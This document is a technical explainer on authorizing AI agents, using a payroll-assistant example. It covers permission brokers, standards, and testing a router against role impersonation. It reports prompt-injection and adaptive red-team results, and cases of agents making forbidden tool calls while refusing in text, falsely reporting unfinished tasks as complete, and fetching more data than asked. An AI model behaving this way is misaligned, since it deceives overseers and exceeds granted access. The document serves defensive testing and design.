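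Each check took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, and issuing a new token took about 5.4. These times exclude network delays, which would be much longer than either step if the broker ran on another machine. The experiment didn't use a live model, and the researchers haven't yet connected the broker to the toolkits they examined. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code. The results show that such a design can work, but not how much effort a company would need to install it.

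### Six checks and their cost

The broker checks each call separately. *Bounded Agents*, published the same month, adds checks that depend on the task and on the agent's earlier actions. An action goes ahead only if it passes all six checks.

1. Identity: the agent belongs to the recorded chain that starts with the user.
2. Scope: the action, resource and type of data lie within the narrowed grant, the action doesn't complete a forbidden combination, and the session stays within set budgets, such as a maximum number of irreversible actions.
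3. Context: the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. Approval: a high-impact action has a person's approval.
5. Evidence: the system can write to its log.
6. Intent: the action fits a task description that the user's side fixed at the start.

For the approval check, the system computes an impact score for each action a,

I(a) = w_ρ ρ(a) + w_β Bl(a) + w_σ Se(a),

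where ρ measures how hard the action is to undo, Bl how widely it could do damage and Se how sensitive the data is. Each lies between 0 and 1, and the company sets the weights w. If I(a) exceeds a threshold θ, the action needs an approval token that works once, for that exact action with those exact values. A manager's approval of Ana's $40 claim therefore couldn't cover a $4,000 one.

Muruaga measured how much the system reduced task completion on AgentDojo, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and averaging three runs. In the strict setting, the system refused every action that needed approval, as if no approver were available. In the interactive setting, a simulated person approved any action that had failed only the approval check.

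| Area of work (task–attack pairs) | Tasks completed without the checks | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (560) | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking (144) | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel (140) | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack messaging (105) | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all pairs, a willing approver cut the loss from 13.9 to 8.6 percentage points, and the remaining loss came from the other checks. The loss also varied a lot by area, with travel tasks losing nothing in the interactive setting and messaging tasks losing 13 points.

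A company's own rules could obstruct more work than Muruaga's did, because Muruaga wrote a separate configuration for each area and corrected faults and unworkable rules before the final runs. A first attempt at rules for Ana's assistant wouldn't have had that preparation. But payslip requests are much more predictable than general office work, so narrow rules might obstruct fewer of them.

The checks also do not examine the values passed to a permitted action, a gap that the design for Ana covers elsewhere. *Bounded Agents* deliberately leaves the checking of values to other software. In InjecAgent, another public set of attacks on agents, the rules on forbidden combinations stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attempts at direct harm succeeded. Those attacks needed only one permitted action with harmful values. Removing one forbidden pair from the rules let 39.9%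 of the data thefts through.

### What guardrails and filters add

Guardrails check text rather than permissions. Some are filters on a model's input or output, and others are instructions in the system prompt. They can reduce the number of hostile calls that reach the enforcement point, as Bedrock's guardrail did in Unit 42's test. They can also detect problems that permission rules don't cover, such as a salary in the text of an IT ticket.

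Paul and Nandy's experiment gives some idea of the benefit. They attacked their six agents in 14 ways, through user messages, tool results, messages between agents and manipulation of the orchestrator. Cleaning text whenever it passed between agents or came back from a tool reduced successful attacks through tool results by 78%. With all four of their defences on, which included signed messages and the limits on each agent's tools as well as filters, the overall success rate of injection fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. The exact percentages deserve caution because the workshop slides reporting them don't give the number of attempts.

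Even with a 4.2% success rate per attempt, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 16 independent attempts. Paul and Nandy also report that attackers who adapted to a defence succeeded more than 85% of the time against the best single defences. Instructions in system prompts did little to keep agents within their permitted scope, and 67% of the agents, including some with such instructions, could still exceed it in at least one way.

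Stronger models reduce the problem but haven't removed it. Muruaga cites a contest with 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, in which every model complied with some attacks, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. A model-based guardrail has the same weakness, and it can also refuse legitimate requests, as the tests of model reviewers showed.

Better filters couldn't replace the permission check, because the payroll manager could legitimately send the same sentence that the system should refuse from Ana. A filter that received the caller's permissions and applied them correctly every time would itself be a permission check.

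Filters also have no speed advantage. A full check by a guardrail model in VotalAI's product takes about 190 milliseconds per request, roughly 70,000 times as long as one decision by the broker running on a laptop, although a deployed broker would add network time.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

No standard yet covers the whole path from Ana's login to the payroll system. MCP has the most settled rules for agents, and they took their current form in July 2026. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six changes to authorisation and says that none introduces a fundamentally new concept. For example, if a response names the login service that sent it, the program must now check that name so that it doesn't confuse one service with another. MCP mostly applies existing OAuth practice to agents, so companies can often use the login systems they already have.

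The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards, is at an earlier stage. Kasselman and colleagues, who include engineers from AWS, OpenAI and Okta, wrote their recommendations as an IETF draft. An IETF working group adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under the group's own name in September 2026, according to the IETF's record of the original. The new version is still a draft, and companies have no obligation to follow it.

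Another draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), combines several OAuth extensions to support delegation through a chain of agents. Aaron Parecki of Okta co-wrote both that draft and Kasselman and colleagues' recommendations, so the two may converge. For now, Kasselman and colleagues put the user in a token's "sub" claim and the agent in its "client_id", whereas OAuth token exchange names the agent in an "act" claim. If Ana's payroll system checks the wrong claim, it won't identify the calling agent.

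In the United States, NIST (2026) published a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation in February and took comments until 2 April. The paper came from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which produces practical security guides. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the announcement of a conference session, counts more than 600 formal responses and describes a demonstration project as planned. On the project's own page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project is only a "potential" one, and the centre is still inviting comments. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

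The centre has published a summary of the comments but no guide yet. In a post that draws on the comments, NIST says that many of the weaknesses have affected identity systems for decades. NIST also lists single-agent and multi-agent systems among the proposed subjects for additions to its general catalogue of security controls. So for now, a company building Ana's assistant has to combine existing standards itself.

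### Harm that passes every check

Ana can misuse rights she has, so a request can pass every check and still do harm. *Bounded Agents* also looks for forbidden combinations of actions only within a single session's history. Muruaga confirmed that an attacker got past the rule by reading confidential data in one session and sending it out in the next. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions among the main unsolved problems.

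Some defences address this by tracking data instead of permissions. Dantuluri and Sundi describe FIDES, a system that labels data by how confidential and trustworthy it is, then uses code to enforce rules about where labelled data may go. Such a rule could prevent hidden text from causing an agent to copy Ana's salary into an IT ticket, but it wouldn't detect a train journey she invented for an expense claim.

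A grant can also be broader than the task. Kasselman and colleagues make no recommendations on how to translate a request into permissions, although every later check relies on that translation. Grants can also grow under MCP's rules, because a program that lacks a permission should request a new token covering both that permission and those it requested before. This spares the user repeated prompts, but if Ana's assistant followed the rule all day, a token that started with one payslip could come to cover all five of her permissions. A separate token for each task would avoid this but require more exchanges.

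Finally, people may approve requests without reading them. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, warns that constant prompts cause "consent fatigue". MCP's maintainers have tried to reduce the number of prompts. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) describes an extension, declared stable in June, that lets a company decide centrally which MCP servers its staff may use, with a single login for all of them. Ana would see fewer prompts, but the administrator would be approving her access to a server without knowing whether she wants a particular action.

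Kasselman and colleagues say that when an action needs a person's approval, a click inside the assistant isn't enough, and the login service should issue a matching grant, for example after Ana confirms the action in an app on her phone. They note that the existing protocol for this doesn't work well for approvals in the middle of a task. Even a well-designed prompt depends on the person's attention, which Muruaga's study couldn't test because its approver was simulated. A company can reduce the number of prompts by requiring approval for actions such as changing the bank account that receives a salary, but not when Ana reads her own payslip.

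## Testing a router for impersonation and bypass

Ana's company can build all these checks and still leave one specialist on an old service account, so it has to test the finished system. OWASP, an open community that publishes security guidance, describes how to do this for conventional software in its *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet*. Developers write an authorisation matrix, a table of features and the roles that may use them. A program then logs in as each role, calls every feature and compares the responses with the table. OWASP recommends running this test on each new release, because most authorisation faults appear when developers add or change a feature without working out the effect on permissions.

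### The test matrix

A router needs a larger test matrix because callers can claim roles they don't have. Each case lists the caller's true role, the role they claim, the specialist that should handle the request, and the action. The correct result depends only on the true role and the action.

Suppose the company tests four roles: sales representative, HR officer, finance officer and IT administrator. All four have Ana's five permissions. Each of the other 15 belongs to one role only, with four for HR, six for finance and five for IT. The tester sends every request in five ways:

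- with no claim;
- with a statement that the caller holds the job the action requires;
- with a request that the assistant act as the specialist concerned;
- with a statement that somebody in authority has approved it;
- with text that imitates a message from the operator or the login system.

Four roles, 20 actions and five ways of asking give 400 cases. The action determines the specialist and the claimed role, so these add no cases. For the five actions open to everyone, the caller can claim any other role. The cases without a claim are a baseline. If Ana can export the accounts without claiming a role, the cause is a missing permission check, not impersonation.

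Each of the 15 restricted actions is forbidden to three of the four roles, so 15 × 3 × 5 = 225 cases are forbidden and 175 are allowed. Every forbidden case is paired with an allowed one in which someone who has the permission sends the same message. If Ana falsely says she is a finance officer and asks for the ledger, the system should refuse, but it should show the ledger to a finance officer who sends the same words. A system that refuses everything fails the 175 allowed cases, much as it fails half the contexts in Jing and colleagues' AuthorizationPairs benchmark.

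If a test doesn't include matching permitted requests that the model should carry out, a model that avoids using tools can look safe. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) sent manipulative requests to six models with simulated workplace tools. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted no forbidden call in 80% of tests, compared with 21 to 33% for the others. But Claude made no tool call in 74% of its tests. Among tests with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11 to 24% of the time. The researchers also included permitted requests, but checked only that these didn't lead to forbidden calls, so a model that did nothing would have passed.

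### Where to read the result

The tester should use the log of tool calls and the state of the test records to decide whether a case passed, because the assistant's reply can suggest that an attack succeeded when it failed, or failed when it succeeded.

A model can refuse a request in its text after the forbidden tool call has run. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 such cases even when the system prompt told the models to check authorisation before calling a tool. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's.

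Testing the model in a chat without its tools is also misleading. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matching harmful requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe call when it had tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) also concludes from its own tests that "written refusal cannot certify that the call was withheld".

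The opposite error is a reply that reports an action that never happened. *HINTBench* (2026) calls this a "state false report" and gives the example of an agent that says it sent an email after the email tool returned a failure. If Ana's assistant told her it had approved her claim when the finance system had refused, a tester who read only the reply would record a bypass that didn't occur.

A successful call may not show the final result. In *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026), agents had to bring a system into a required state by a deadline. They failed to do so in 23 of 56 trials but reported 21 of those as complete, and in 20 of the 21 they had checked the system at least once first. A monitor that checked whether calls succeeded and services were running accepted 14 of the 23 failed trials. At Ana's company, a forbidden payment might wait in a queue until the evening, so the tester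 should read the records again after any delayed work has finished.

Reading a record doesn't change it, so the tester needs another way to detect forbidden reads, such as putting a unique invented value in each test employee's payslip and expense claims. If a colleague's value turns up in Ana's replies, in a tool result during her session or in a ticket she can open, the data has leaked. This also catches leaks through shared memory or stored answers, which may involve no tool call.

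Testers should record attempted calls separately from their effects, so they can measure both how often the model gives way and whether anyone got past the access control. Cartagena and Teixeira ran their tests with and without code that blocked forbidden calls. The models attempted such calls about as often in both conditions, though the study could have missed a difference smaller than 10 to 13 percentage points. But with blocking on and a neutral prompt, the planted personal data appeared in replies less often, by 6 to 31 points depending on the model.

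The code that flags forbidden calls also needs checking. The study's code flagged 3.8% of permitted requests overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek V3.2's. In one case, DeepSeek was asked to confirm a single logging setting, did so, and then fetched the entire configuration. The log must include each call's arguments, because only they show that the model took more than the user had asked for.

### Three kinds of finding

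A failed case can mean that the router adopted a persona, that the request reached the wrong specialist, or that a forbidden action ran, and each needs a different fix.

| Finding | Evidence | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Persona adopted | The reply uses the specialist's voice, but the log shows no handoff and no call | Take confidential material out of the router's prompt; tell it to say when it lacks access |
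| Wrong specialist reached | The log shows a handoff or relayed message to a specialist that the case doesn't allow | Build the list of specialists from the caller's login record; limit the history passed on |
| Forbidden action executed | The target system accepted the call, a record changed, or a planted value leaked | Check the caller's permission in code, at the enforcement point and in the target system |

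A stricter prompt might stop the router from imitating the finance specialist, but it wouldn't add a missing permission check, and adding the check wouldn't stop the router from inventing a list of claims. One test case can produce several findings, and the tester should record each one.

Whether a handoff is correct depends on the caller. A handoff to finance is a failure for a contractor who may only open IT tickets, but not for Ana, who may use finance, even if she asked the assistant to "act as" the finance specialist. If the log shows that the specialist attempted a forbidden call and the enforcement point refused it, the access control passed the test, although many such attempts suggest that the model is easy to mislead.

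The tester needs to see the handoffs to separate these findings. Promptfoo, a widely used testing tool, can access an agent's handoffs and tool calls only if the developer installs code to export them, according to its guide *Evaluate OpenAI Agents (Python SDK)*. When a specialist uses a service account, the finance system's log may also not show which test led to a call. The tester can solve this by giving every test its own identifier and passing it along with each call.

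### What 400 clean results prove

Suppose all 400 cases pass. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and the rule of three estimates how high it could be. If each case fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 400 cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3/400, or 0.75%. At that rate, a company that received 1,000 such requests a day would get seven or eight wrong decisions a day.

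That limit covers both bypasses and wrongful refusals. A bypass can occur only in the 225 forbidden cases, so the limit for bypasses is 3/225, or 1.3%. For wrongful refusals it is 3/175, or 1.7%.

The cases also aren't fully independent. If the five ways of making a request always succeeded or failed together, the 225 forbidden cases would count as only 45, and the limit would rise to 6.7%. Running the matrix three times wouldn't produce 1,200 independent cases either. Cartagena and Teixeira ran each of their cases three times and warned that their significance tests overstated the evidence because the repeats were similar.

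The rule comes from medical statistics, where it is used when a trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked before relying on a count of zero. Similarly, finding zero failures in a router is weak evidence if the tester read only the replies.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to messages like those in the matrix. An attacker who reads each refusal and changes approach will eventually send messages unlike any of them, and one of these might work every time. *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* (2026), from the security company NVISO, reports an adaptive attack on a small demonstration chatbot. The software gave the model each user's role and permissions, and only the model enforced them. The chatbot passed 86.7% of ordinary access-control tests, and 73.3% when another model kept rewriting the requests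 to get past its refusals.

These percentages fit a set of only 15 cases, with two failures in the ordinary run and four in the adaptive one, so the size of the difference is uncertain. NVISO also warns that an adaptive strategy won't always find more failures. Still, a company should run adaptive attacks as well as the matrix, and report how many attempts it allowed for each goal. A result such as "no success in 50 attempts" is better evidence of how the router handles a persistent attacker than a rate from single attempts.

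### Testing the code without the model

In a test through the chat window, the enforcement point receives only the calls the model writes. If the model declined all 225 forbidden requests, the permission check never ran, and the test would not reveal that it was missing. The tester therefore also needs to replace the model's output with the forbidden call, as *Bounded Agents* did, while the login, tokens, gateway and target systems work as usual.

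A test program logs in with Ana's account, starts an HR request and submits a correctly formed call to approve someone's leave. The gateway should refuse it. The program then sends the call directly to the HR system, which should also refuse it, since a working gateway can hide a fault in the system behind it. Finally, the program repeats the test from an HR officer's account, where the call should succeed. If it fails there too, the earlier refusals may only show that the call was badly formed.

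There are 80 pairs of role and action, and the program can try them all. For these pairs the result is a complete check, so the rule of three isn't needed. The test requires no model, so it's cheap enough to run on every release, as OWASP recommends. The tester should add cases that depend on other details:

- a colleague's employee number in the function for reading one's own payslip;
- a missing or expired token;
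- a token issued for a different specialist;
- a call from the HR specialist that asks the finance specialist to act.

Once the code passes these tests, the company needs the chat tests mainly to find false personas, routing errors, refusals of lawful requests, and leaks that don't involve a tool call.

### What public tools cover

Promptfoo is an open-source tool for red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Its plugins generate test messages, and its strategies rewrite the messages or carry on a conversation to make them more effective.

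Promptfoo's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC) Plugin* describes a plugin that generates requests for data or functions beyond the user's role, and attempts at administrative actions without proper authentication. These prompts often look like routine support requests, including some in which the user claims they should have administrator rights. Separate plugins test access to other people's records and to privileged functions. A company can also define several test users and have the tool generate a set of cases for each, using that user's session.

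The RBAC plugin only tests attempts to exceed the user's role, so a chatbot that refused every request would pass. The company has to write its own tests with similar requests that the user's role permits. It also needs to run more tests than the default, which Promptfoo's *Red team Configuration* gives as five per plugin. With no failures in five independent tests, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

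By default, a model grades each case as a pass or a failure. Promptfoo's *About the Grader* says that this grader judges the output using the company's written description of the application, and that many wrong verdicts come from descriptions with too little detail. In the NVISO test, the grader missed one failure, and the pass rate fell from 93.3% to 86.7% after a person reviewed the results. The grader marked another case as a failure because the reply claimed to contain a confidential file. That verdict may have been right, but a model could also have written such a reply without opening any file.

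Promptfoo can use better evidence if the company turns on tracing, which records the agent's internal steps. Promptfoo's *How to red team LLM Agents* describes giving this record to the grader so that the grader can tell an agent that said it wouldn't act from one that called the forbidden tool. Testers can also write exact rules, such as one that fails a case if a specific function ran with a specific order number. When tracing is on, the attacking model also receives a summary of the record unless the tester turns that option off. An ordinary user like Ana couldn't see which guardrail stopped her, so sharing the summary makes the test harsher than one limited to what she could see.

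Other tools differ in how much they observe. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* describes a tool that evaluates the whole conversation and the record of tool calls. Microsoft's PyRIT tests how models behave, but Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that it has no built-in way to run tools or check enforcement. Any of these can produce varied attacks, but a company still has to supply the permission matrix, check its own records and write the tests that bypass the model.
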